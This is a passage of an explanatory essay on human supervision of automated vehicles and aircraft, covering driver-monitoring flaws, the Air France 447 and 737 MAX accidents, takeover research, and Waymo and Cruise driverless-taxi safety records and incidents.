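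Ford's monitor uses a camera on the steering column to track the driver's eyes and head. The software divides the driver's surroundings into zones, such as the instruments, the central screen and the windscreen, and treats the driver as attentive only when they are looking at the windscreen. If the driver looks elsewhere for five seconds, the car shows a visual alert, and it also chimes unless the driver is looking at the instruments. If the driver keeps looking away, the alerts become more insistent and the car eventually brakes to a crawl or a stop.

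The timer restarts whenever the camera registers a look at the road, even one of 0.2 seconds. In principle, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and repeat this for the entire trip without an alert. That driver would watch the road 4% of the time, and at 120 km/h the car would cover 160 metres between glances. The San Antonio driver's last three looks at the road were each long enough to reset the timer, but the NTSB judged them too short for him to recognise the Honda as a hazard. The software classified him as attentive throughout those five seconds, with medium to high confidence.

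Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, asks for more from cars that want its top rating:

| | Ford's monitor in the two crashes | Euro NCAP's requirements |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted together | Counted as distraction at 10 seconds in any 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds, for repeated looks away |
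| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Detected |

The last row is relevant to the Philadelphia crash, where the monitor recorded the driver looking at the road for the full five seconds before impact. A still image from two seconds before the crash showed her holding a dark object that looked like a phone near the top of the wheel. NTSB investigators asked a man in an identical car to look at a phone held in the same place, and the software recorded him as looking at the windscreen every time. The camera points at the driver's face from the steering column, so it cannot capture what is between the face and the windscreen.

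This monitor also could not detect that the driver was drunk, because Ford designed it to detect distraction, not impairment or drowsiness. The Mach-E has a separate feature that checks a person's steering for signs of drowsiness, but it only works while the person is steering.

### Can better monitoring fix this?

The NTSB wants US regulators to require monitors that add up short glances away from the road and recognise a phone in front of the driver's face. Such rules are feasible, since the European Union has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026. They would fix the flaws that let these two drivers' distraction go undetected, but it is less certain that they would have prevented the crashes.

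Recordings from the San Antonio crash establish only 10 to 13 seconds of looking away in the last 30 seconds before impact, though the driver may have looked away at other moments too. Euro NCAP's limit is 10 seconds. The NTSB calculates a total of 14 to 20, but it includes all of the long look that led to the first alert, 29 seconds before impact, and most of that look happened before the 30 seconds began. Euro NCAP's count would also have restarted if the driver had looked at the road for two seconds between the alerts, and nobody knows whether he did. Under Euro NCAP's simpler rule about long looks, the second alert would have come at least 10 seconds before impact instead of 8. That would have helped only if he had then kept his eyes on the road, and he was soon looking at the screen again after the alert he did get.

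Even a monitor that tracked the eyes perfectly would not catch every driver who fails to act, because a person can look straight at a hazard and expect the car to deal with it. Victor and colleagues tested this on a track in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). They had 76 people supervise a very reliable self-steering car for about half an hour, then put a stationary object in its way that the car did not respond to. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, so a monitor would have counted them as attentive, and the researchers had told them the system had limits. Even so, 21 hit the object while looking at it.

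Drivers also learn how the monitor works. In her *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes* (2026), NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy described a study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They followed drivers over time and found that the drivers learned the sequence of warnings and fitted other activities into the gaps. Faster responses to alerts can therefore look like success in the data, when drivers may only be learning how to return to their phones sooner.

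Crash statistics do not yet settle the matter. The Insurance Institute found in 2024 that partial automation had not lowered crash rates, though it had earlier found that forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking together halved rear-end crashes. But its comparison covered partly automated cars from model years 2013 to 2019, so we can't infer much from the result about newer camera-based monitors. The official US database of crashes with Level 2 systems is no better guide. Tesla accounts for about 85% of the reports, largely because its cars transmit crash data automatically, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from the driver's post in an online forum. Nobody counts the silent failures that drivers catch in time, so we can't calculate how often they miss one.

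Ford says, according to WDBO, that BlueCruise is not fully autonomous, that it monitors drivers, and that they must be ready to take control at any time. The NTSB found no pre-existing mechanical defect in either car, and the Insurance Institute and *Consumer Reports* had both rated BlueCruise favourably against its competitors. Yet both cars, with one of the better monitoring systems on the market, drove into stationary vehicles without slowing down. The NTSB criticised the design, including the quick timer reset and the loose speed limits.

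However, automation can improve the situation awareness of drivers who have a motive to stay attentive, so supervising a car does not inevitably make people less aware. De Winter and colleagues base this finding on a review of experiments and on interviews with users of Tesla's Autopilot. Experimenters can supply the motive with instructions or a reward, and it only has to last for one session. The interviews are closer to ordinary driving, but people don't reliably report their own attention. The San Antonio driver, for example, told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road".

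Carmakers can also design a car to give the driver a reason to keep paying attention. The NTSB considers this a stronger approach than warnings and points to work by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura on systems that yield more easily to the driver's steering. The driver can feel that such a car holds its lane less precisely, which discourages overreliance. This works only in systems that require hands on the wheel.

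## Why do people who respond in time still act wrongly?

On the night of 1 June 2009, the autopilot of an Airbus A330 disconnected over the Atlantic, and a co-pilot immediately took control. This was an excellent response by the measures used in takeover experiments. Less than four and a half minutes later, the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

Takeover time ends with the first deliberate action, whether that action helps or makes things worse. Pilots have far more training than drivers, and flight recorders capture what they say and do, so aviation accidents show most clearly how a prompt response can go wrong.

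### Air France 447

Air France 447 was three hours and 41 minutes into its flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, with the captain resting and two co-pilots at the controls, when its airspeed readings stopped agreeing. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, according to the French investigators' findings quoted in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). Because the readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected and the flight computers switched from "normal law" to "alternate law", a different set of rules for turning the pilot's stick movements into movements of the aircraft. In normal law, the computers stop the pilot from pulling the aircraft into a stall, but the A330 loses this protection in alternate law.

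An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. This angle, called the angle of attack, is different from the angle of the nose above the horizon. An aircraft that is falling fast can be deeply stalled with its nose only slightly raised, and pilots recover by lowering the nose.

The following sequence is from the final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau. In it, the "pilot flying" is the co-pilot in the right-hand seat.

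| Time (UTC) | Aircraft | Pilots |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects and the aircraft rolls right. The left speed display falls from about 275 knots to 60. A stall warning sounds briefly, twice. | The pilot flying says "I have the controls" and moves the stick left and back. |
| 2:10:16 | The nose rises to 11° within ten seconds. | The other pilot says "we've lost the speeds" and mentions alternate law. The pilot flying moves the stick almost fully from side to side. |
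| 2:10:36 | The left speed display is correct again, at 223 knots. The aircraft is near 37,000 feet and climbing. | The other pilot has asked him several times to descend, and he has lowered the nose somewhat. |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning sounds again, this time continuously. | The pilot flying selects take-off thrust and raises the nose. |
| About 2:11:06 | All three speed displays agree, at 185 knots. | The pilot flying keeps raising the nose. |
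| 2:11:37 | The aircraft is losing height. | The other pilot takes control. The pilot flying takes it back almost at once, without announcing it. |
| About 2:11:45 | The angle of attack exceeds 40°. The speed readings become invalid and the stall warning stops. | The captain has just returned. |
| 2:12:02 | The aircraft is still stalled. | The pilot flying says "I have no more displays", and the other pilot says "we have no valid indications". |
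| About 2:12:17 | The angle of attack falls, the speed readings return and the stall warning sounds again. | The pilot flying lowers the nose. |
| 2:14:28 | The recording ends. | |

About a minute after the disconnection, all three speed displays were correct again. The crew's main problem was now the climb, which had slowed the aircraft by about 90 knots. An aircraft in level cruise can usually fly through a minute of unreliable speed readings if the pilots keep pitch and thrust unchanged.

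### Startle and the first explanation

Startle is an involuntary reaction to something sudden, and for a few seconds it can make a person's movements larger and less controlled. The co-pilot's first stick movements are consistent with startle, though a flight recorder can't show whether he was startled. He had called the cabin crew four minutes earlier to warn them of turbulence, so he was expecting trouble, but of a different kind.

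They are also consistent with narrowed attention, the tendency under stress to concentrate on one part of a task and lose track of the rest. The aircraft was rolling, and the pilot flying was working hard to level it while the nose rose. The other pilot noticed the climb and said so. By 2:10:49 the roll was under control and the nose had come down to about 6°, so the aircraft was briefly close to recovery, but the stall warning sounded two seconds later.

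Fixation is a likelier explanation for the next three and a half minutes, which startle can't account for. People who fixate hold on to their first explanation even when later evidence should change it. "We've lost the speeds" was correct when the co-pilot said it. It was correct again at 2:12:02, but now because the aircraft was falling so steeply that the system could no longer measure its speed properly. The BEA's history of the flight quotes nobody mentioning a stall, although the warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds.

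The stall warning became misleading. It stopped when the stall was deepest, because the readings it depended on had become invalid. When the pilot flying finally lowered the nose, which was correct, the readings became valid and the warning came back. To someone who didn't know how the system worked, lowering the nose would have seemed to be causing the stall.

I think this weakens the claim that the crew simply ignored the evidence. Some of the evidence was misleading, and the crew had just seen their speed displays fail, which gave them a reason to distrust the other instruments too.

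### Acting for the wrong mode

The change to alternate law also made a mode error possible. In normal law, a pilot can pull the stick fully back and the computers will keep the wings from stalling, but in alternate law the same movement can cause a stall. If the pilot flying was counting on that protection, his action was right for the mode the aircraft had just left. The other pilot had mentioned alternate law 35 seconds before the continuous warning began, but we can't tell from the recordings whether the pilot flying had taken this in.

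De Winter and colleagues report that research has found mode errors to be more likely when a machine has many modes or changes modes by itself. The A330 changed its control law automatically while the pilots had several other things to deal with. De Winter and colleagues also list mode errors among the factors in accidents at sea and in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

Ordinary cars now also have several separate assistance systems, such as lane-keeping, automatic emergency braking and traffic-light detection, and drivers can find it hard to tell which are active. Suppose a driver steers around a pothole, and the car switches off lane-keeping but leaves cruise control on. Because the car holds its speed, the driver may well assume that it's still steering. If the driver then looks down at the screen, neither the driver nor the car is steering.

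A mode error can also be a mistake about who is in control. On Air France 447, control changed hands twice, and a little over two minutes later both pilots were moving their sticks at the same time. The A330's sticks are not mechanically linked, so neither pilot could feel what the other was doing.

### The response Boeing counted on

The pilots in the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents were already flying by hand when the trouble began. They had to recognise that an automatic system was counteracting their inputs, and Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would.

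The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose up at a high angle of attack. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) counteracted this by adjusting the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It was active only in manual flight with the flaps retracted, and it relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. Pilots could stop or reverse each adjustment with the trim switches on the control wheel, but MCAS would act again after five seconds if the sensor reading stayed high. To stop it altogether, they had to use a separate pair of cutout switches.

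Boeing had not told airline pilots about MCAS before the first accident.

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes three flights on which the left sensor gave a false high reading. Two were consecutive flights by the same Lion Air aircraft with different crews.

| | Lion Air, the flight before | Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 |
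|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor disagreement | About 20° | About 20° | About 59° |
| First MCAS input | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 9 seconds |
| First response | Trims the nose up | Trims the nose up | Trims partly back after about 3 seconds |
| What followed | After several inputs, the captain uses the cutout switches. He turns them back, the problem returns, and he uses them again. | The crew extend the flaps for almost two minutes, then retract them. MCAS acts more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew do not fully counter the last few inputs. | After a second input, the crew discuss the cutout switches and apparently use them. The nose stays heavy. |
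| Outcome | Lands safely | Crashes, killing 189 | Crashes, killing 157 |

Besides moving the stabiliser, the false reading set off the stick shaker, a stall warning that vibrates the control column, around take-off on all three flights. It also made the captain's speed and altitude displays disagree with the first officer's. The Lion Air 610 crew asked air traffic control for their altitude and later their speed, evidently to find out which instruments to believe. This was a sensible question, and the captain's instruments were wrong, but the crew could have established that without learning that the same fault was also moving the stabiliser.

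Extending the flaps had stopped MCAS, but without knowing that MCAS existed and when it was active, the crew had little reason to connect the flaps with the trim.

Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise such a failure, counter it with normal control movements, immediately trim away any extra force on the column, and then follow the memorised procedure. It therefore concluded that a crew would recognise "continuous" nose-down trim as a runaway stabiliser and use the cutout switches.

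MCAS trimmed intermittently, though. It ran for about ten seconds, stopped, and could start again five seconds after the pilot corrected the trim. Each correction worked briefly, which may have made the problem look less like a runaway stabilizer.

Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a flight simulator, but only by moving the stabiliser the way MCAS would. The test did not include the faulty sensor, so the pilots could concentrate on the stabiliser without a stick shaker or disagreeing displays to deal with. The test therefore showed how pilots handle an isolated trim problem, which none of the three crews had.

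Boeing based its judgment of how dangerous an MCAS failure would be on how it expected pilots to respond. It rated unintended MCAS operation as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", and this rating set the safety requirements for the systems behind MCAS. The safety of the design therefore depended on an assumption about pilots that nobody had tested under realistic conditions.

The first Lion Air crew solved the problem, but that doesn't show Boeing's assumption was reasonable. They solved it only after several MCAS inputs, and they switched the system back on once before leaving it off. The NTSB found that the crews' responses on all three flights, including the one that landed, differed from what Boeing had assumed.

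The Ethiopian crew's case is harder to explain by misdiagnosis, because they discussed the right switches after only two MCAS inputs. But the aircraft was still out of trim when they cut off the electric trim, and they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The recorder shows two short electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests the switches were back on. MCAS acted again five seconds later. Finding the right procedure was not enough to recover from the state the aircraft was in by then.

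The NTSB based all this on preliminary accident reports, and its chairman at the time, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that it was not analysing the pilots' actions, according to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*. It criticised the certification process. US rules already required alerts to be intelligible when several occur together. But when the NTSB issued its seven recommendations, it noted that the official guidance gave no clear direction on how manufacturers should account for simultaneous alerts when estimating pilots' responses.

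Crews in very simple aircraft, not just new and complicated ones, have been overwhelmed by alarms and taken the wrong course of action, according to an NTSB official quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019).

A simple rule such as "trust the stall warning" would not have worked in both cases, because the warning was true on Air France 447 and false on the 737s. In both cases, the crew had good reason to think that some of their instruments were wrong.

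### Awareness and spare capacity

A person who understands the situation may still have too little attention left to deal with it. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, tried to separate this problem from a failure to understand the situation. They used the 57-driver simulator experiment described earlier, in which every driver had seven seconds to take over.

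In each drive, the car drove itself on a two-lane motorway until it detected a collision ahead. The driver had to take over, change lanes to avoid it and then give control back to the car. In the memory task, which came before the takeover request, drivers watched a blue box move around a screen and pressed a button when its position matched an earlier one. In the hardest version, they had to remember where it had been two steps before. The researchers analysed 466 takeovers, after excluding those with missing data or mistakes in the procedure.

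The researchers measured situation awareness by combining drivers' ratings of their own alertness and understanding with eye-tracking data, such as how often drivers looked at the road. Spare capacity is a driver's capability minus the demands of the task. The researchers measured it by combining drivers' own ratings of both with eye-tracking data, such as how soon drivers checked a side mirror.

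The researchers then trained statistical models to predict each driver's performance. The basic model used only the driver's characteristics, such as age, experience and driving style. The table shows how much the typical prediction error fell when they added awareness or spare capacity to the model. An asterisk marks a change that was not statistically significant.

| What the model predicted | Adding situation awareness | Adding spare capacity |
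|---|---|---|
| Time to press the takeover button | 9% | 3%* |
| Time to look at the road | 10% | 1%* |
| Takeover time | 6% | 12% |
| How risky the takeover felt | 13% | 26% |
| Satisfaction with own performance | 16% | 37% |
| Largest steering angle | 3%* | 10% |
| Hardest acceleration | 1%* | 14% |
| Hardest braking | 3%* | 13% |
| Shortest time to a collision | 1% larger error* | 3%* |

Drivers with better awareness looked up and pressed the button sooner. After that, drivers steered and braked more sharply if they had less spare capacity. Adding awareness to a model that already included spare capacity barely improved its predictions of takeover time, perceived risk and control movements. This suggests that designers need both to get drivers to look at the road and to give them a task easy enough to handle.

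The causal direction is uncertain, though. Drivers rated the demands of the task and their own ability after each takeover, so someone who had just braked violently was likely to rate the takeover as difficult. Low capacity may have led to hard braking, but the braking may also have lowered the rating. The eye-tracking measures have a similar problem, because a late look in the mirror is part of a slow takeover and would be expected to predict it.

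The two concepts also overlap, because the situation awareness questionnaire included a rating of spare attention. Neither significantly improved predictions of how close a driver came to a collision, which is the table's most direct measure of safety.

More importantly, the drivers had almost nothing to misdiagnose. They knew a request was coming, since it arrived 30 to 60 seconds into every drive, and the right response was always to change lanes. The Air France and 737 crews had to work out what kind of problem they had. The experiment can't show how much understanding matters when the problem varies, so its finding that situation awareness played a small role may not apply to cases like theirs.

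### Do people lose the skill to take over?

Bainbridge predicted that operators would lose skills they no longer practised. This idea, usually called deskilling, is plausible and widely repeated, but the direct evidence for it is weaker than one might expect.

In a 1958 laboratory experiment by Ammons and colleagues, described by de Winter and colleagues, people learned to keep a model plane level and pointing straight ahead while disturbances pushed it off course. When they came back one to two years later, they did worse in their first 15 minutes than at the end of their original practice, so the skill had faded and they needed time to warm up again. A handover can leave much less time than that. Air France 447 was in the air for only four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and a driver may have ten seconds.

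Other research found that people generally retain this kind of continuous control skill well, but more readily forget procedures made up of separate steps. If this applies to pilots, they may still be able to hold an aircraft level after they have forgotten what to do about an unusual failure. Air France 447 partly fits this pattern. The pilot flying had the roll under control within 44 seconds, but the crew never carried out a stall recovery.

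However, the participants in the Ammons experiment had stopped practising without supervising an autopilot in the meantime. Supervising one might keep some skills alive or give people false confidence in them. To test whether automation itself causes the loss, researchers would need two similar groups of operators, one that gave up the automation for a long period and one that kept using it. De Winter and colleagues point out that this is difficult to arrange. An airline, for example, seems very unlikely to agree to it.

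The evidence so far is correlational, so it can't show whether a lack of practice makes pilots worse at flying by hand. If a study finds that pilots who rarely fly by hand fly less accurately, the lack of practice may be the reason, but perhaps better pilots enjoy flying by hand and choose to do it more often. Pilots on long routes also differ from those on short routes in their schedules, fatigue and number of landings, any of which could explain the difference in accuracy.

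The training records of the Air France crew suggest that the two co-pilots had little recent practice at flying by hand. In the six months before the accident, the pilot flying had flown 368 hours but made only 16 landings, about one every 23 hours. The other co-pilot had made nine, and before the outward flight to Rio he had not landed an A330 for more than eleven weeks. Landings are only a rough measure of practice at flying by hand, though, so it is hard to judge a single case from these records.

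But both co-pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the previous season, the pilot flying only four months earlier. Their stall training was much older, dating from 2004 for the pilot flying, and the records list it under their qualification for another aircraft, the A320. Their skill in handling a stall may have faded, they may never have fully learned it for high altitude, or they may have had it but been unable to use it because they did not realise they were in a stall. They also had to work out what was going wrong, whereas pilots in a simulator session on unreliable airspeed usually know in advance.

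### The crash in Katy, Texas

A recording can also show exactly what a driver did without showing why. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 was driving along a residential street in Katy, Texas, with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) engaged. This is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road throughout. The street ends at a junction where traffic must turn right, but the car went straight on and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside.

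The driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator to 100%, according to preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). The car was travelling at more than 70 mph (113 km/h) when it crashed on a street with a 30 mph limit.

The driver had told police that the self-driving software was on, while an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2026) presents the pedal data as suggesting that the software was not to blame. These accounts may both be true. The NTSB says the driver had engaged the system and had overridden it, so we can't tell who was controlling the speed just from knowing that the software was on. Overriding the system also doesn't mean switching it off, although *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) describes it as disabled. The preliminary report does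 not explain what the system was doing with the steering.

It is not known why the driver pressed the pedal. Campbell reports that he said he had "passed out", and he never applied the brake. The data show how far the pedal went down but not whether he meant to press it, so they don't justify counting the crash as a mode error or a case of startle.

The crash does show a difficulty with treating a driver's input as proof that the driver has taken control. A firm press on a pedal can override the automation even if the driver doesn't understand the situation or isn't conscious. Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July, according to Covering Katy News' *NTSB Confirms Tesla Driver Overrode Full Self-Driving Before Fatal Katy-Area Crash*. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and the US road safety regulator has opened its own investigation.

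## Can the human be left out altogether?

If people take over late, miss silent failures and act on the wrong explanation, the simplest remedy may be to stop relying on them. Thomas Sheridan, the MIT engineer who distinguished sharing control from trading it in 1978, later doubted that keeping a person involved is always wise. In *Human centered automation*, Sheridan (1995) observed that people may perform poorly as monitors, supervisors and backups. He also asked whether a system becomes less automatic the more "human-centred" it is, to use a label that was fashionable at the time.

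De Winter builds on this argument in the debate he published with colleagues. He says nuclear plants and high-speed trains keep their operators "hands-off" in critical situations because a person in the loop can add slow and unreliable input at the worst moment. A reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down without human approval when measurements pass set limits. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the emergency cooling also started by itself, but operators who had misread the water level cut it back, and part of the core melted. A train at 300 km/h needs about three kilometres to stop, so its driver can't rely on seeing trackside signals. Onboard equipment calculates the permitted speed and brakes if the driver exceeds it.

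In these examples, the automation only stops a process, and a few measurements are enough to trigger it. Operators still run the plant, and drivers still drive the train. Driving on a city street is harder to automate, because a car that stops in the wrong place can create a new danger, and no simple measurement shows when it should stop.

### Taking control at the last second

Automatic emergency braking applies the same idea to cars. The system divides the distance to an obstacle by the closing speed to get the time to collision, and brakes when that time has almost run out. De Winter and colleagues give 0.8 seconds as an example of the threshold. A car approaching a stationary obstacle at speed *v* is then 0.8*v* metres away, and at a deceleration *a* it needs *v*²/2*a* metres to stop. It stops in time if

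*v*²/2*a* ≤ 0.8*v*, which means *v* ≤ 1.6*a*

With emergency braking of 8 m/s², the limit is 12.8 m/s, or 46 km/h. A car travelling at 100 km/h would still hit the obstacle at about 73 km/h, although it would have lost almost half its kinetic energy. These figures assume the brakes reach full force at once. Braking earlier would prevent more crashes but also cause more false alarms.

Abbink, who argues for shared control in the same debate, does not object to these systems. They act so late that nobody presses the accelerator and trusts the car to intervene, so they don't encourage overreliance the way a car that steers continuously does.

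The US Air Force has gone further with its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which has flown in F-16 fighters since 2014. It takes over when a pilot is about to fly into the ground. A warning may be useless then, because the pilot may be disoriented or have passed out in a tight turn. The computer keeps calculating the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard at that moment, and compares this path with a digital map of the ground ahead, plus a safety margin. Only when the path is about to touch the margin does the computer level the wings, pull up at about 5 g and give control back to the pilot.

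The designers made Auto GCAS intervene this late because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. By the early 2020s, it had saved about a dozen aircraft, according to the Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. Nobody can know whether the pilots would have recovered without it, but an unconscious pilot seconds from the ground had little chance.

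MCAS on the 737 MAX also overrode pilots, because of one faulty sensor. A system that intervenes at the last second is only worth having if its evidence of danger is very good. Neither emergency braking nor Auto GCAS shows that a machine can do the rest of the job, as a driverless taxi must.

### How often do driverless taxis crash?

The best evidence comes from Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, whose cars carry passengers at SAE Level 4 with nobody at the wheel. Two analyses compare these cars with human drivers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) presents an independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports the latest figures from Waymo's own analysis.

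| | Insurance Institute | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Crash data for the taxis | Federal reports | Federal reports |
| Period | 2021 to 2024 | Up to June 2026 |
| Driverless distance | About 50 million miles | 271.3 million miles |
| Compared with | Human drivers in the same areas and years, over about 222 billion miles | Human drivers in the same counties, weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives, without freeways |
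| Crashes a person would report to the police | 68% fewer | Not among its main measures |
| Crashes with any injury | 81% fewer | 82% fewer |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | Not given | 95% fewer |

The Institute first had to make the two kinds of crash comparable. Companies must report even minor contact, whereas people report only about half of their crashes to the police. Its researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash. They judged that only 22% of the 736 crashes would have been reported, and 64 of those involved a Waymo car with no human driver. Human drivers would have had about 200 such crashes over the same distance.

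Because the estimate rests on only 64 crashes, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%. The reviewers' judgement adds more uncertainty, but Waymo's advantage would disappear only if they had wrongly dismissed about 136 of its crashes. Their method is also biased against Waymo in one respect, because they counted all the Waymo crashes that a human driver ought to report but only the human crashes that people did report.

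Waymo's own analysis needs a different correction, because it raises the human injury crash rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Up to March 2026, Waymo's cars had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, against an adjusted human rate of 3.91. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.66 and the reduction would be 73% instead of 82%.

The results by city depend heavily on the comparison. In Waymo's data, its cars had between 0.57 and 0.93 injury crashes per million miles in all five areas. The human benchmark varied far more, from 2.03 in Phoenix to 7.25 in San Francisco, where Waymo's reduction was largest, at 90%. But the Institute, counting all police-reportable crashes, found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco, against 71% in Los Angeles and 76% in Phoenix. In Austin, it found 4% more crashes than for human drivers, though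 the sample was small.

According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), some critics think that comparing Waymo's cars with the average human-driven car, which may be old or have a distracted driver, mostly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re also compared Waymo's cars with the newest human-driven cars, and found about 90% fewer bodily injury claims over about 25 million miles. That answers much of the objection about old cars, though Waymo was again a party to the analysis. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody records how many miles they drive.

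Waymo cars also travel empty between trips, so they have fewer people on board to injure. Counting only crashes in which an airbag opened in any vehicle largely avoids this problem, and Waymo had 82% fewer of those too. Deaths are still too rare to compare. Human drivers in the US cause a little over one death per 100 million miles, so at that rate they would cause about three over Waymo's whole distance.

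The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than people do on city streets is now strong. It doesn't show whether a driverless car is safer on a motorway, the setting of the handovers described earlier, because Waymo's comparison excludes motorways. We also can't conclude much about other companies, since only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

Critics of full automation often say that it ignores the human element. These crash rates show that removing the driver doesn't always make a car more dangerous, but the criticism could still mean several things, which need separate answers: designers' mistakes stay in the system, people still do essential work elsewhere, the machine has to deal with people around it, or unforeseen cases need human judgement.

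### Designers' mistakes stay in the system

Bainbridge pointed out that designers who remove the operator for being unreliable are human too, and that designers' errors can be a major source of operating problems. She had no figures for this because those who had collected them were reluctant to publish numbers so hard to interpret.

The clearest case in driverless cars comes from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but also hit her before it stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which the car was supposed to pull over out of traffic as its minimal risk manoeuvre. It moved off with the woman underneath and dragged her about six metres.

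Pulling over is sensible after a minor bump, but here it was disastrous because the software had lost track of the person the car had hit. Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to examine the crash, concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised the car had hit something and not driven on without checking. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in 2024.

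Designers can also fail to correct a known mistake. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December 2025 because they could pass school buses with flashing red lights. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had finished installing software to fix the problem. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating whether the fix was adequate. Waymo says it has received no citations for these violations since March 2026.

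A software mistake is present in every car that runs the same version, whereas a human driver's bad habit affects one car at a time. An effective correction can reach all of those cars too, which is an advantage over retraining millions of drivers. The crash rates above already include the crashes caused by Waymo's design mistakes, so these mistakes haven't cancelled out its advantage. But the rates are weaker evidence about a rare mistake that could affect the whole fleet on the same day, even after fifty million miles without one.

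### People leave the car but not the system

Bainbridge opened her paper with a remark by Bibby and colleagues that even highly automated systems, such as electric power networks, need people to supervise, adjust, maintain and improve them. Driverless taxis also need mechanics to repair them and crews to collect those that get stuck. After the Cruise crash, firefighters had to lift the car off the woman.

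The people closest to the driving are the remote staff, whose work can take two forms:

| | Remote assistance | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| What the person does | Answers a question from the car or suggests a route | Steers, accelerates and brakes over a video link |
| What controls the car | The car's own software | The person |
| Effect of a delay | The car usually waits longer | The person steers by an old picture |
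| Staff needed | One person can help many cars in turn | One person for each car being driven |

Waymo relies mainly on remote assistance. If the software can't determine whether a lane is closed, for example, the car can send its camera images to a person for an answer. The software still has to act on that answer safely, so the person never has to stop a car that is about to hit something.

In remote driving, even a short delay matters. If the video and the returning command together take 0.3 seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels more than four metres before the command can have any effect, even if the driver reacts instantly. The delay also makes steering difficult. A remote driver correcting a drift sees an out-of-date picture and may keep turning the wheel after the car is back in its lane, so the car starts to weave. Remote drivers usually drive slowly as a precaution.

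A ten-second delay is harmless to a car that asks for help while parked at the kerb, but more serious for one waiting in a junction with a fire engine behind it. Delay also depends on staffing, and it can grow quickly. Suppose that 1,000 taxis each ask for help once every two hours and that each answer takes 30 seconds. On average, about four people are busy at a time, so a team of 20 looks generous.

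Now suppose something makes every car request help after every three minutes of driving. The team can give 40 answers a minute, and each answer lets one car drive for three minutes, so only 120 cars are moving at any time. Another 20 are being helped. The remaining 860 are stopped in a queue, and each waits more than 21 minutes for an answer. The company would need about 143 people to avoid a queue.

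Something like this happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut the power to about 130,000 customers and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and by its own account they crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day. But some cars sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. The requests came so close together that the staff fell behind, and cars stood in the road and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening. It then changed the software to give cars information about power cuts, so that they could proceed with less help.

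Full automation therefore still depends on people, but their mistakes are less urgent than in a car that needs a driver to take over. A slow driver in a Level 3 car may cause a crash within seconds, while a slow remote assistant more often causes a traffic jam, provided that the car has found a safe place to wait. However, the assistant starts out not knowing what happened before the request, and a wrong answer can send the car on when it should have stayed put.

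### Pedestrians, police and passengers

A driverless car also has to deal with people who are not part of its design, such as pedestrians and cyclists, and it can handle most everyday encounters with them. Up to March 2026, Waymo counted 6 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with 81 expected for human drivers, and 9 that injured a cyclist, compared with 56 expected.

Other drivers remain a problem. Almost half of Waymo's injury crashes were rear-end collisions. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the research paper behind the Institute's figures, found that Waymo cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. Waymo has less influence over people who follow too closely than over its own driving.

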